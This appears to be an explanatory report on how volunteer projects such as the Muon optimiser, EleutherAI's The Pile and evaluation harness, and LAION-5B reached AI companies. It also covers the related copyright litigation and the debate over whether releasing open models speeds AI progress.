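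4. It multiplies the result by the learning rate and subtracts it from the parameters.

The third step distinguishes Muon from older methods. Mathematicians can split any matrix into independent directions, each with its own strength. A few strong directions usually dominate a model's updates, and Muon's designers suspect that some of the weak ones are important for learning. Muon first scales the update X so that no strength exceeds 1, then repeatedly replaces it with:

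aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each repetition changes a direction's strength from x to ax + bx³ + cx⁵. The designers chose a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. If an update has two directions with strengths of 0.995 and 0.1, one repetition changes them to 0.70 and 0.34, and a second changes them to 1.11 and 0.99. The first direction starts about ten times as strong as the other and ends only 12 per cent stronger. The procedure needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly.

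DeepSeek uses the same three numbers for eight repetitions in training DeepSeek-V4. These repetitions leave the strengths varying somewhat around 1, so DeepSeek adds two more with the values 2, −1.5 and 0.5, which bring the strengths to 1. DeepSeek still uses AdamW for the model's input and output layers, as Muon's designers recommended.

### From a contest to Moonshot and Arcee

Muon began in a contest to train a small GPT quickly. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had published simple code for training a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. Keller Jordan started a competition to reach the same quality in the shortest time on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs. The contest's code repository, *modded-nanogpt*, lists the first records:

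| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's original |
| 6 June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate, rotary embeddings |
| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon |
| 11 October 2024 | 22.3 minutes | Improvements to Muon |

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun cut the record time to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Many of the latest improvements had appeared only in the contest's code.

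Jordan considers a contest better evidence than an ordinary paper, because researchers often compare a new optimiser with a badly tuned version of Adam. In the contest, anyone who could make Adam work as well as Muon could have switched back to it and claimed a record. The next 12 records, set by seven people, all used Muon. This is strong evidence for Muon on small models, but the contest couldn't show whether it would work on a model thousands of times larger, which Jordan listed as an open question.

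*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024), the project's own description of the method, lists seven designers. Yuchen Jin provided most of the GPU time and tested the method on larger models. The Simons Foundation reports that Jordan now works at OpenAI. OpenAI discloses so little about its training that outsiders can't tell whether it uses Muon.

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, was the first to apply the Muon optimizer on a large scale. In early 2025 it reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same result. Jianlin Su, a Moonshot researcher who had invented rotary embeddings, wrote about why the company chose Muon. Nvidia now supports Muon in its training software and says developers used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-5, two of the best open models.

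Arcee chose the Muon optimizer partly because Moonshot had used it to train Kimi. Arcee had trained its first model with Adam, but wanted to build a much larger one in six months. Lucas Atkins, its chief technology officer, told Interconnects in January 2026 that Kimi had just come out and showed that Muon could produce a good model "if implemented correctly". Nathan Lambert, who conducted the interview, later became a paid adviser to Arcee. Nobody had trained a Kimi-sized model with Adam for comparison. Arcee tried Muon on two smaller models before using it for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. The four models Arcee trained in this period cost a total of $20 million, including salaries.

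Developers disagree about how much Muon saves:

| Source | Size of model | Reported advantage over Adam or AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan and colleagues | 124 million parameters | 1.35 times faster |
| Jordan's team | 1.5 billion | 10 hours instead of 13.3 |
| Wen and colleagues | Up to 520 million | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | About 1.1 times |
| Moonshot | Various | About twice as efficient |
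| Sirovatka and colleagues | 400 billion | Learns more from each token, no figure |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | Faster and more stable training, no figure |

Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW carefully in their 2025 comparison of optimizers. They projected that Muon's advantage over AdamW would disappear above about 7 billion parameters, according to the online notes *Muon: A Scalable Matrix Orthogonalization Optimizer for LLM Training*. Companies have since used Muon on far larger models, so their engineers evidently don't believe this projection. But the companies' reports are weak evidence on the size of that advantage, because most give no direct comparison at full scale.

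Part of the disagreement may be about batch size, the number of tokens a model processes before each update. Sirovatka and colleagues say Muon works with larger batches than AdamW does. A developer with thousands of GPUs needs large batches to keep them all busy, so Muon could be worth more to a company than a comparison on a small model would suggest. Muon also saves memory because it stores one running total for each parameter, while Adam stores two. But each update takes longer, and *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which describes a faster way to do the third step, warns that this extra time grows rapidly with model size.

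### What companies added to Muon

Companies have published many improvements to Muon. Moonshot, for example, described how Muon can make attention scores grow at large scale until training becomes unstable. Its remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the query and key parameters when the scores get too high. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another large language model, adopts QK-Clip. Arcee and DeepSeek instead normalise the query and key vectors before computing the scores.

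Another difficulty is that the third step needs a whole matrix, while large training programs spread each matrix over many GPUs. In one early version, every GPU reassembled the matrix and repeated the same calculation. Motif's developers assign each matrix to a single GPU, which does the calculation once. Atkins said that when Arcee began, no widely available version of Muon could run across so many GPUs.

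DeepSeek has also changed how Muon updates attention parameters. A transformer layer has several attention "heads", each with its own query and key parameters, which developers usually store together in one matrix. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports better results from updating each head separately, and says that the developers of GLM 5 and Kimi K3 found the same. In 2024 Vlado Boza, one of Muon's original contributors, found that Muon worked better when applied to the query, key and value parameters separately than to all three together. Updating each head separately extends this idea, although DeepSeek may have reached it independently.

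The contestants could not have done this work themselves, because most of these problems appear only in models far too large for a contest on eight GPUs. But anyone can now read about the solutions.

### EleutherAI's evaluation harness

Developers also need to measure their models. To do this, they must decide how to word each question, how many worked examples, if any, to show the model first, and how to identify its answer. EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness puts these choices into shared code, so anyone can run the same test in the same way on different models.

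EleutherAI's volunteers found that scoring the full answers on the MMLU benchmark, instead of their letters, can raise results as much as making the model 26 times larger. In one EleutherAI example, the full answer is "Branch of the thyrocervical trunk" and the letter is C. A likely explanation is that the model often recognised the right answer but had trouble connecting it with a letter.

Scoring full answers gives short ones an advantage, because longer answers tend to be less probable. If each token in a correct six-token answer has a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of only 1.6 per cent, and a wrong one-token answer with a probability of 10 per cent would beat it. Testers can correct for length in more than one way, and the choice changes the scores again. Two companies can therefore publish MMLU scores that are not comparable, although they appear to be.

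Companies still have similar problems. JetBrains says a prompt-formatting error lowered Mellum 2's scores on part of a long-text test. Because the error affected every version of the model, the company used the results to rank the versions and warned readers not to rely on the absolute numbers.

It is harder to establish which companies use the harness than which use Muon, because many reports don't name their testing software. Phang and colleagues say that many language modelling groups use it, but they name no companies. The clearest commercial example is Hugging Face, which ran its public Open LLM Leaderboard on the harness. That gave other developers a reason to care about the harness's results even if they used different software internally. Many of the harness's thousands of users may also work at companies, but private testing leaves no public record.

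### From OpenAI's image models to a volunteer's program

Image generation shows how quickly volunteers can build on a company's release. In January 2021 OpenAI presented DALL-E, which made images from text descriptions. It did not release DALL-E, but it did release CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. EleutherAI's members realised that although CLIP couldn't generate images, it could guide a program that could.

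Their first system, VQGAN-CLIP, combined CLIP with an existing image generator called VQGAN. The generator draws an image from a set of numbers, and CLIP scores how well the image matches the user's description. The program then calculates how to change the numbers to improve the score, and draws the image again. On EleutherAI's server, 500 rounds took eight and a half minutes. A bot let anyone there request pictures, and EleutherAI recalls that it had made more than 35,000 by July 2021. Users found that they got much better images when they added "unreal engine", the name of software for making video games, to their descriptions, because CLIP had learned from high-quality pictures with those words in their captions.

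The image generators OpenAI released that July were diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove a little at each step until an image appears. OpenAI had trained them on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into fixed categories, and judged that they could produce only images in those categories.

Six days later, RiversHaveWings wrote CLIP-guided diffusion, a program that used CLIP at each step to push the half-finished image towards a text description. Neither CLIP nor the diffusion model needed further training. EleutherAI admits that such programs made clearly worse images than DALL-E, but estimates that they took tens or hundreds of thousands fewer GPU-hours to train.

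OpenAI had supplied both the diffusion models and CLIP. Its assessment of the diffusion models was apparently right when they were used alone, but OpenAI seems not to have considered what people could do by combining them with CLIP, which was already public. EleutherAI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how it made the assessment.

Volunteers then improved on each other's programs, producing many variants of VQGAN-CLIP after seeing its public code. In one week in early 2022, three new image models in turn became the best available. Stability AI then hired most of EleutherAI's image researchers, and so benefited from skills they had developed partly with another company's models.

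### Scooping, credit and who gains

EleutherAI's public chat exposes it to scooping, in which someone else publishes an idea first. Phang and colleagues worry about uncredited copying, and also that a company or well-funded university could carry out an idea faster than volunteers, even if it credits the source. Volunteers are vulnerable because they often take a long time to write up their work. EleutherAI joked that people had used VQGAN-CLIP a billion times by the time the paper came out.

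EleutherAI tries to protect its claims by describing findings on its blog and citing its own tweets in papers. In one of these tweets, from 2021, Biderman answers doubts about whether rotary embeddings are as good as the group claims. Phang and colleagues say such measures are not always enough, but they don't describe particular cases or say how often the measures fall short, so readers can't tell from their account how serious the problem is.

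Inventors seem to get credit when they publish something that others can easily cite. Su began with blog posts and Jordan with public code, yet both DeepSeek and Arcee cite them by name. Jordan's page includes a ready-made citation. People who test, explain or improve a method are easier to overlook. When DeepSeek and Arcee cite Su for rotary embeddings, they don't mention EleutherAI's tests. The companies may not have relied on those tests, but readers of their reports would not learn that a volunteer group helped make the method popular.

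Companies gain the most money from a more efficient training method because they spend the most on training. At the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour used earlier for CoreWeave, the contest's original 45-minute run costs $12 and a three-minute run costs 80 cents. If a company spends $100 million on a training run, a method that is 1.1 times as efficient saves it about $9 million, and one that is twice as efficient saves $50 million. Neither Su nor Jordan would automatically receive any of those savings. Both got jobs at leading AI companies, although they might have been hired anyway.

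Smaller developers can rely on published results instead of running experiments they couldn't afford. Arcee spent about two months choosing its model's design and looked for methods that other laboratories had already tried. It could risk using Muon because Moonshot had published its results with the method. Volunteers also benefit when companies release models and improved code, as OpenAI did with CLIP and DeepSeek did with its attention software.

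Researchers have also turned the contest into a test for AI agents. In each of the 19 tasks in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, an agent gets the code for one record and must reproduce the improvement that led to the next. Prime Intellect, some of whose staff helped train Trinity Large, let agents search for new records and published about 10,000 logs of their attempts. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they had trouble coming up with new ideas and needed new records from human contestants to keep improving.

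## How volunteer-built training data reaches companies

Open communities also supply text and images that companies use to train their models. Unlike borrowing a training method, using a dataset involves copying books, articles or photographs, and other people usually own the rights to them. The two best-known volunteer datasets, EleutherAI's The Pile and LAION's LAION-5B, have both led to lawsuits.

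### The Pile and Books3

EleutherAI's members collected The Pile between June and September 2020. They worked in their own time and without funding, according to *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022). Anyone who gathered new data was invited to co-author the paper.

Most developers of large language models then relied heavily on Common Crawl. In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) combined a filtered sample of Common Crawl with 21 other sources, totalling 825 GiB (one GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes), because they expected models to learn more from a varied mix. They repeated the sources they thought best, so one pass through the mix includes Wikipedia three times and Books3, a collection of books, one and a half times. Repetition increases the mix to 1,254 GiB. Books3, which is 101 GiB before repetition, makes up 12 per cent of that (101 × 1.5 ÷ 1,254).

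| Source | Size before repetition | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 227 GiB | 18% |
| Medical papers (PubMed Central) | 90 GiB | 14% |
| Books3 | 101 GiB | 12% |
| Web pages that Reddit users recommended | 63 GiB | 10% |
| Research preprints | 56 GiB | 9% |
| Code from GitHub | 95 GiB | 8% |
| 16 other sources | 193 GiB | 29% |

Books3 contains 196,640 books. Shawn Presser, an independent developer and a co-author of the paper, made it from a copy of Bibliotik, a private site where members shared pirated ebooks. EleutherAI named Bibliotik as the source. EleutherAI wanted books because a model can learn from their length how a story or argument continues over many pages. The average book in Books3 is more than 120 times as long as the average web page in The Pile.

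The Pile was a large dataset that companies could download for free. Gao and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2 on it and found that these models predicted many kinds of text better than models trained on Common Crawl. This gave companies published evidence that training on The Pile worked.

### Companies that used The Pile

In January 2022, Biderman and colleagues listed several outside users of The Pile. The Israeli company AI21 Labs had used it to train Jurassic-1, and the Beijing institute BAAI had used it for Wu Dao. Other developers had used only parts of it. Meta, Bloomberg and Apple later named The Pile in papers about their models.

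| Company | Model | What it used |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Jurassic-1 (2021) | The Pile |
| Nvidia and Microsoft | Megatron-Turing NLG (2021) | Selected parts, including Books3 |
| Anthropic | Research models (2021) | Selected parts, with no mention of Books3 |
| Meta | LLaMA (2023) | Books3 |
| Bloomberg | BloombergGPT (2023) | The Pile, for about a quarter of its training data |
| Apple | OpenELM (2024) | The Pile with duplicates removed |

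Companies' papers are an incomplete record of the data the companies obtained. Anthropic's entry doesn't include Books3, but a judge later found that co-founder Ben Mann had downloaded the collection in early 2021.

Data can also reach companies through copies of other datasets. *RedPajama* (Weber, Fu et al., 2024) describes an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data, which had included Books3. It reports that developers used RedPajama datasets for Snowflake's Arctic and Salesforce's XGen. Because there are several RedPajama datasets, this doesn't prove that either company trained on Books3.

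### LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

LAION's volunteers wanted a public collection of images with captions, like the private one OpenAI had used to train CLIP. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, describe how they made it:

1. A program searched Common Crawl's web pages for images with alt text, the description that a website provides for people who can't see the image.
2. About 300 small rented computers downloaded the images in batches of 10,000.
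3. The volunteers discarded tiny images, very short captions and duplicates.
4. CLIP turned each image and caption into a vector. The volunteers then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and other pairs that scored at least 0.26.

This reduced about 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion pairs. LAION published the captions and links to the images, but not the images themselves.

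*LAION Roars*, an article based on a Bloomberg interview with co-founder Christoph Schuhmann, puts the cost of the work at only roughly $10,000. That figure is plausible. Each computer needed 10 to 15 minutes per batch, so 300 computers would have taken 116 to 174 days to download 50 billion images, which fits the period when LAION did the work, September 2021 to January 2022. At an illustrative price of $5 a month each, 300 computers would have cost $7,500 over five months. Volunteers also ran CLIP on their own machines.

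LAION paid for its servers through crowdfunding, a donation from Hugging Face, and $9,000 to $10,000 from Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI. In *LAION-5B*, the announcement published on 31 March 2022, Beaumont thanked three sponsors, Hugging Face, Stability AI and Doodlebot, for computing resources. Testing the data by training new versions of CLIP took much more compute, which a German public supercomputer provided. The new versions performed nearly as well as OpenAI's originals.

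Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Its developers trained it first on LAION's 2.3 billion English image-text pairs, then on 170 million high-resolution images, and finally on images that a program had predicted people would find attractive. Google used an earlier LAION dataset to train its image generator, Imagen.

LAION had advised against commercial use of its LAION-5B dataset. Schuhmann and colleagues strongly recommended using it only for academic research, and Beaumont advised against using it for industrial products. But LAION released the dataset's links and captions under a licence that allows commercial use, so companies were free to ignore the advice, and one of LAION's sponsors was among the first to do so.

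### The "data laundering" charge

In October 2022 the writer Andy Baio accused technology companies of "data laundering". He argued in *AI data laundering* (2022) that leaving data collection and training to non-commercial groups "allows corporations to avoid accountability and potential legal liability". A court may be more forgiving of copying by researchers, even if a company later sells the resulting model.

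The charge doesn't fit The Pile well. EleutherAI had no funding for it and finished collecting the data months before announcing its deal with CoreWeave. Presser made Books3 independently. Companies benefited from the work, but there is no sign that any of them commissioned it.

LAION-5B is a harder case:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | OpenAI presents DALL-E and releases CLIP |
| March 2021 | Volunteers open LAION's chat server |
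| 7 July 2021 | LAION holds its founding meeting |
| September 2021 to January 2022 | LAION collects and filters the data |
| 31 March 2022 | LAION announces the dataset and thanks Stability AI |
| August 2022 | Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion |

Stability AI was sponsoring LAION at least five months before it released a product trained on LAION's data. However, the volunteers say they started because of DALL-E, and Mostaque's donation was tiny for a company that would soon seek a valuation of $4 billion. The donation was probably too small to buy control of the project, but its size also suggests that Stability AI could easily have paid for the whole dataset itself. If so, LAION's non-profit status might have been worth more to the company than its labour. The funding record can't show whether Mostaque thought of it that way.

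LAION's main defence is that its data is open to everyone. Schuhmann and colleagues point out that large companies already had private collections, including one of 6.6 billion image-text pairs at Google, while outside researchers had nothing comparable. Schuhmann has also turned down job offers from several technology companies.

This answers the suspicion that LAION was working for Stability AI, but not Baio's concern about accountability. When the photographer Robert Kneschke asked LAION to delete his pictures, LAION replied that it had nothing to delete because it stored only links. Its lawyers then billed him €979 for making an unjustified claim.

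### The German case against LAION

Kneschke sued over one photograph. LAION had downloaded a watermarked copy from a stock agency's website to compare it with its caption, although the site's terms prohibited automated downloading. German copyright law has two exceptions that might apply:

- **Section 44b** lets anyone, including a company, copy works for automated analysis unless the rights holder has objected in a machine-readable form.
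- **Section 60d** lets research organisations do so for non-commercial research even if the rights holder has objected. An organisation loses this right if a company has decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results.

Because of the second exception, Baio's charge matters legally: a non-profit can sometimes copy works that a company can't.

The regional court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024 (LG Hamburg, 2024). It held that making a dataset is a step towards research and that giving it away is non-commercial, even if companies use it. Kneschke had argued that Stability AI controlled LAION, partly because one of LAION's co-founders had joined the company. The judges didn't accept this as evidence of decisive influence (Wolters Kluwer, *Kneschke vs. LAION*). According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, they considered only the nature of the research, not LAION's funding.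 Sponsorship alone therefore doesn't prove data laundering in the legal sense.

The appeal court, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, agreed in December 2025. It ruled that Section 44b also protected LAION, because the agency's objection had not been machine-readable (*KI und Urheberrecht*, 2025). By that reasoning, a company could have copied the same photograph without help from a non-profit.

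The Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026, as Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026) reported, and will rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* notes that the appeal ruling covers only making datasets, not training models on them. LAION-5B contains only links, so a company that trains on it must download the images and needs its own legal grounds for doing so. In a separate case about song lyrics, a Munich court held in 2025 that Section 44b covers copying to prepare training data but not copying during training.

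The European Union's highest court may soon give broader guidance. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) reports that Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the court, concluded on 3 November 2026 that EU law usually permits AI training on protected works, but not on works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites. His opinion doesn't bind the court and concerns Google's Gemini, not a volunteer dataset. But if the judges adopt it, a developer in Europe would struggle to defend using Books3.

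### Rulings and settlements elsewhere

In June 2025, US judges ruled in two cases involving Books3. Both rulings concerned fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent.

Thirteen authors sued Meta, whose paper on LLaMA named Books3 as a source. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on their books was fair use, but only because the authors failed to show that it harmed the market for their work. Chhabria thought that training without permission would be illegal in many other cases.

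In the case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The case also revealed Mann's download of Books3, along with millions of books from two other pirate collections. Under these rulings, a company might be allowed to train on a book and still be liable for how it obtained the copy.

Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a settlement that the court approved, according to ComputerBase's *Bücher illegal für KI-Training genutzt*. The settlement set no legal precedent, and it did not cover authors whose books Anthropic had only through Books3, because Alsup had limited the class action to the other two collections.

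In October 2023, a group of authors that included the politician Mike Huckabee sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg, but later dropped the claim against EleutherAI without a ruling.

In August 2024 a US judge let artists pursue their main copyright claims against Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, without deciding whether the company had broken the law. In London, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim over the model's training because it couldn't show that any of the training had happened in Britain. The High Court rejected the rest of Getty's copyright case in November 2025, holding that the model doesn't store copies of the photographs.

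### Abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION knew that its data contained disturbing material. It tagged pornography instead of removing it, so that researchers could study it, and used CLIP to filter out illegal images, but the filter missed some. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory confirmed that LAION-5B contained more than 1,000 links to images of child sexual abuse, as Cybernetic Forests' *LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the Original Sin of Generative AI* recounts.

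LAION withdrew LAION-5B. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the dataset's links against lists from child protection organisations and removing 2,236 of them. That is about one link in every 2.6 million, too few for volunteers to find by checking samples. The new release did not change the copies companies had already downloaded or the models they had trained.

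Thiel could check LAION-5B only because it was public, which supports LAION's argument for openness. Outsiders can't inspect the private collections at Google or OpenAI this way. But because LAION-5B was published, everyone with a copy also had links to illegal images.

### The Common Pile

*Common Corpus* (2025), a paper on another open dataset, cites a news report that an anti-piracy group got Books3, part of the Pile, taken offline in August 2023. This made the Pile harder to share, and EleutherAI responded by building a replacement from text that anyone may legally reuse.

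It first tried to agree on standards with other developers. In June 2024 EleutherAI and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, brought together 30 people from startups, non-profit laboratories and civil society. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training*, set out the resulting framework. It has seven principles, such as letting rights holders state their preferences and making datasets reproducible, and three levels of openness:

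| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rebuild something very similar from the documentation | mC4 |
| 2 | Also download the data | The Pile |
| 3 | Also reuse and share all of it legally | Common Pile |

Reaching the third level takes a lot of manual work. A web page may link to an open licence that covers only one photograph on it. The New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 American books published between 1929 and 1989 are out of copyright because nobody renewed their registration, but no one has worked out which books they are.

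EleutherAI released the Common Pile in June 2025 with partners including Hugging Face, Ai2 and the University of Toronto. Its creators accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose (Kandpal, Lester et al., *The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025). They excluded works whose licences prohibit commercial use. They also excluded text written by AI models because its legal status is unclear. To avoid "license laundering", the reposting of protected works under false open licences, they left out whole sources they didn't trust and checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand.

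The resulting dataset contains 8 terabytes from 30 sources, including patents, court decisions, old books, code and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. Mozilla's foundation and the venture capital firm Sutter Hill Ventures helped fund it, so unlike The Pile, it had commercial funding.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma. The first, trained on 1 trillion tokens, beat models of the same size and training length, including Meta's first LLaMA, on more than half of the tests. It was especially good at code and academic knowledge, but worse at everyday common sense, probably because few personal blogs or hobby sites carry open licences. The second, trained on 2 trillion tokens, was competitive with Llama 2.

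These results show that developers could have built the models of 2023 without unlicensed text, but not that they could build current ones that way. The team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens, while the Chinese company Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on 36 trillion. Qwen3 did better on most of the tests.

No large commercial developer appears to have trained a main product on the Common Pile alone or formally adopted the framework. A few smaller companies have come closer. Staff from Hugging Face worked on both, and the French startup Pleias publishes Common Corpus, which Baack and colleagues place at the third level. Larger companies have less reason to change, since the Common Pile is too small for their training runs and US courts have so far mostly faulted them for where they got books, not for training on them. Some may still include the Common Pile in their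 training data, but outsiders might never know, since Baack and colleagues observe that developers now say little about their data, partly for fear of being sued.

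## Whether open releases advance capabilities or only spread them

Companies have taken models, methods and training data from open communities and hired many of the people who made them, but this doesn't prove that the communities sped up AI progress. A company at the frontier gains little from a free copy of a model it could have built two years earlier, although its competitors might gain a lot. EleutherAI's members discussed the question at length while building their first models because they believed that AI could become very dangerous.

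### EleutherAI's case for release

EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, an essay from 2021, defends the plan to build and publish a model like GPT-3. Its argument has five premises:

1. Some important safety research requires direct access to a large model. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need its parameters, and some abilities, such as learning from a few examples in a prompt, become noticeable only in large models.
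2. Models of GPT-3's size can't cause a catastrophe. GPT-3 already existed and hadn't caused one.
3. Well-funded groups can build such models whatever EleutherAI does. OpenAI's paper had shown that the method was simple and that it worked, so more than 99 per cent of the damage "was done the moment the paper was published".
4. A few actors do nearly all the harm. EleutherAI guessed that the most dangerous 1 per cent would cause over 99 per cent of it, and thought it futile to try to keep the technology from them.
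5. Withholding language models doesn't protect the public from propaganda, which troll farms and recommendation algorithms already spread cheaply. People need to study the attacks and develop defences.

EleutherAI concluded that releasing a model like GPT-3 would do more good than harm. But it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters (about 5,700 times as many as GPT-3), because nobody could know what it might do.

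The third premise matters most. Connor Leahy made the same point in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*, predicting that the falling price of convincing digital content "will not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not". There was good evidence for this. Huawei's PanGu-α and the Korean company Naver's HyperCLOVA, each with about 200 billion parameters, appeared about a year after GPT-3. EleutherAI also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build such a model, almost anyone could. This argument is less convincing, because the volunteers had free chips from Google and CoreWeave and never built a model of that size.

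The argument also assumes that other developers were likely to build similar models and keep them closed. If they were unlikely to build them, EleutherAI's release added to the danger. If they were likely to release them, safety researchers would soon have had access anyway. Both assumptions were plausible in 2021.

The second and fourth premises are weaker. OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused GPT-3, so a year without catastrophe is less evidence that a model anyone can modify is safe. The most dangerous people are not always well funded. A free model makes a difference to a skilled fraudster who can't spend millions of dollars on training.

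### The case against release

The opposite argument predates EleutherAI. In 2019, when OpenAI was withholding the full GPT-2, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* challenged the almost universal belief that access to AI is good in itself. EleutherAI later defended itself with a comparison to Photoshop, which the essay had already questioned because a person has to edit each fake photograph, while a language model can write thousands of fake messages overnight.

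The case against a group like EleutherAI has four premises:

1. Building and releasing models teaches people how to build them. Some of those people then join frontier companies or start new ones.
2. Free models attract money. A startup can sell a product without training a model first, and its success encourages investors to pay for larger models.
3. More people and money bring dangerous systems closer, which leaves safety researchers less time to prepare. This can happen even if every released model is well behind the frontier.
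4. Nobody can recall a released model. If its makers discover a new danger, they can't withdraw the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards.

On this view, developers should keep powerful models private, or at least give them to vetted researchers first. Conjecture's anonymous critics thought EleutherAI should have done that with GPT-NeoX-20B.

EleutherAI's essay answers a somewhat different argument. It considers whether other groups would have built the same model, but not whether the same people would otherwise have learned to train models or investors would have been as interested. Training a model can teach a dozen people a rare skill even if the model itself is redundant when released.

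The fourth premise is the hardest to dispute. A developer that withholds a model can release it later, but a release is permanent. EleutherAI would reply that a staged release has drawbacks too. EleutherAI wanted to help researchers with few resources, and a vetting committee might well have turned away the hobbyists and undergraduates who did much of its work.

### How long it took to match GPT-3

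The two sides disagree mainly about what would have happened without EleutherAI. The dates of the early releases provide a partial test. The table shows months since 28 May 2020, when OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3.

| Model | Maker | Release | Parameters | Months after GPT-3 | Who could get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | – | Not released |
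| GPT-J-6B | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | 12 | Anyone |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | 20 billion | 20 | Anyone |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | 23 | Approved researchers |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | 25 | Anyone, with limits on use |
| LLaMA | Meta | February 2023 | Up to 65 billion | 33 | Approved researchers, until it leaked |

Biderman told the US Senate forum that three of EleutherAI's models had each been the largest open-source language model in the world when they came out, but the lead did not last long. Before GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest public English model was Meta's FairSeq, with 13 billion parameters. Three months after GPT-NeoX-20B came out, Meta gave approved researchers access to OPT-175B and let anyone download smaller versions, including one with 30 billion parameters. EleutherAI recalls that by the end of 2022 the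 largest open model was as big as GPT-3 and GPT-NeoX-20B was in a three-way tie for sixth place, and EleutherAI's members felt that others had taken over.

EleutherAI was right that others would build such models. Because they also released their models, EleutherAI's largest model gave researchers, and anyone who wanted to misuse it, a head start of months rather than years.

But EleutherAI influenced the later models, so they are not a clean test. Meta trained OPT partly on text from The Pile and used rotary embeddings in LLaMA after seeing them in GPT-Neo. EleutherAI lists BLOOM among the projects its members helped start or contributed to. Without EleutherAI, some of these models might have come later or stayed private. Meta, though, had its own engineers, data and computers, so it would probably have lost little time.

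Size is also a poor measure of a model's ability. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion parameters, but Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. By the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, its training took 5.5 × 10²³ operations, about 1.7 times as many as GPT-3's. Meta reported that even the version with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests. Judged by performance, open models therefore took nearly three years to clearly overtake GPT-3, and OpenAI announced GPT-4 less than three weeks after LLaMA's release.

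No open model in the table was ahead of the best closed models when it came out. When EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, Nvidia and Microsoft had already announced a model with 530 billion parameters.

The volunteers came closest to a discovery when they trained GPT-NeoX-20B on a second pass through The Pile. According to EleutherAI's retrospective, this brought the model to 400 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, compared with fewer than 2 for GPT-3. About two months later, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that roughly 20 was the best ratio. EleutherAI says it had trained the first model with the right balance "completely by happenstance". DeepMind had found the ratio through experiments, so here too a company already knew more than the volunteers did.

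### Models, know-how and people

An open release could still speed up progress if others build on the model, learn cheaper methods from it, or enter the field because of it.

Several companies, including NovelAI and GooseAI, built products on EleutherAI's models. In 2023 Databricks, a data software company, trained GPT-J further to make Dolly, a model that follows instructions. These products made existing abilities cheaper and easier to get. Their income could also have advanced capabilities by paying for better models, but there is no public evidence that it paid for any at the frontier. Researchers seem to have had limited interest in how GPT-NeoX-20B changed during training. EleutherAI offered copies saved partway through training to anyone who asked, but had received no serious requests by the time it wrote its retrospective.

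Startups now routinely build on open models. Hugging Face (2026) gives the example of Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service lets customers adapt models and at first offered only open ones. Each customer can try a new way of training without paying for a base model. Some of those experiments may produce methods that frontier companies don't have. This is a more plausible way for an open model to advance capabilities than through its own performance.

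Know-how can help even the most advanced company. Suppose a developer's training compute quadruples every year. A method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient puts the developer ahead by about 25 days (log 1.1 ÷ log 4 = 0.07 years). One that doubles efficiency puts it ahead by six months. Estimates of Muon's advantage cover this range. The calculation assumes that the company uses the method and wouldn't have found it alone. Outsiders can't check either assumption for OpenAI or Anthropic.

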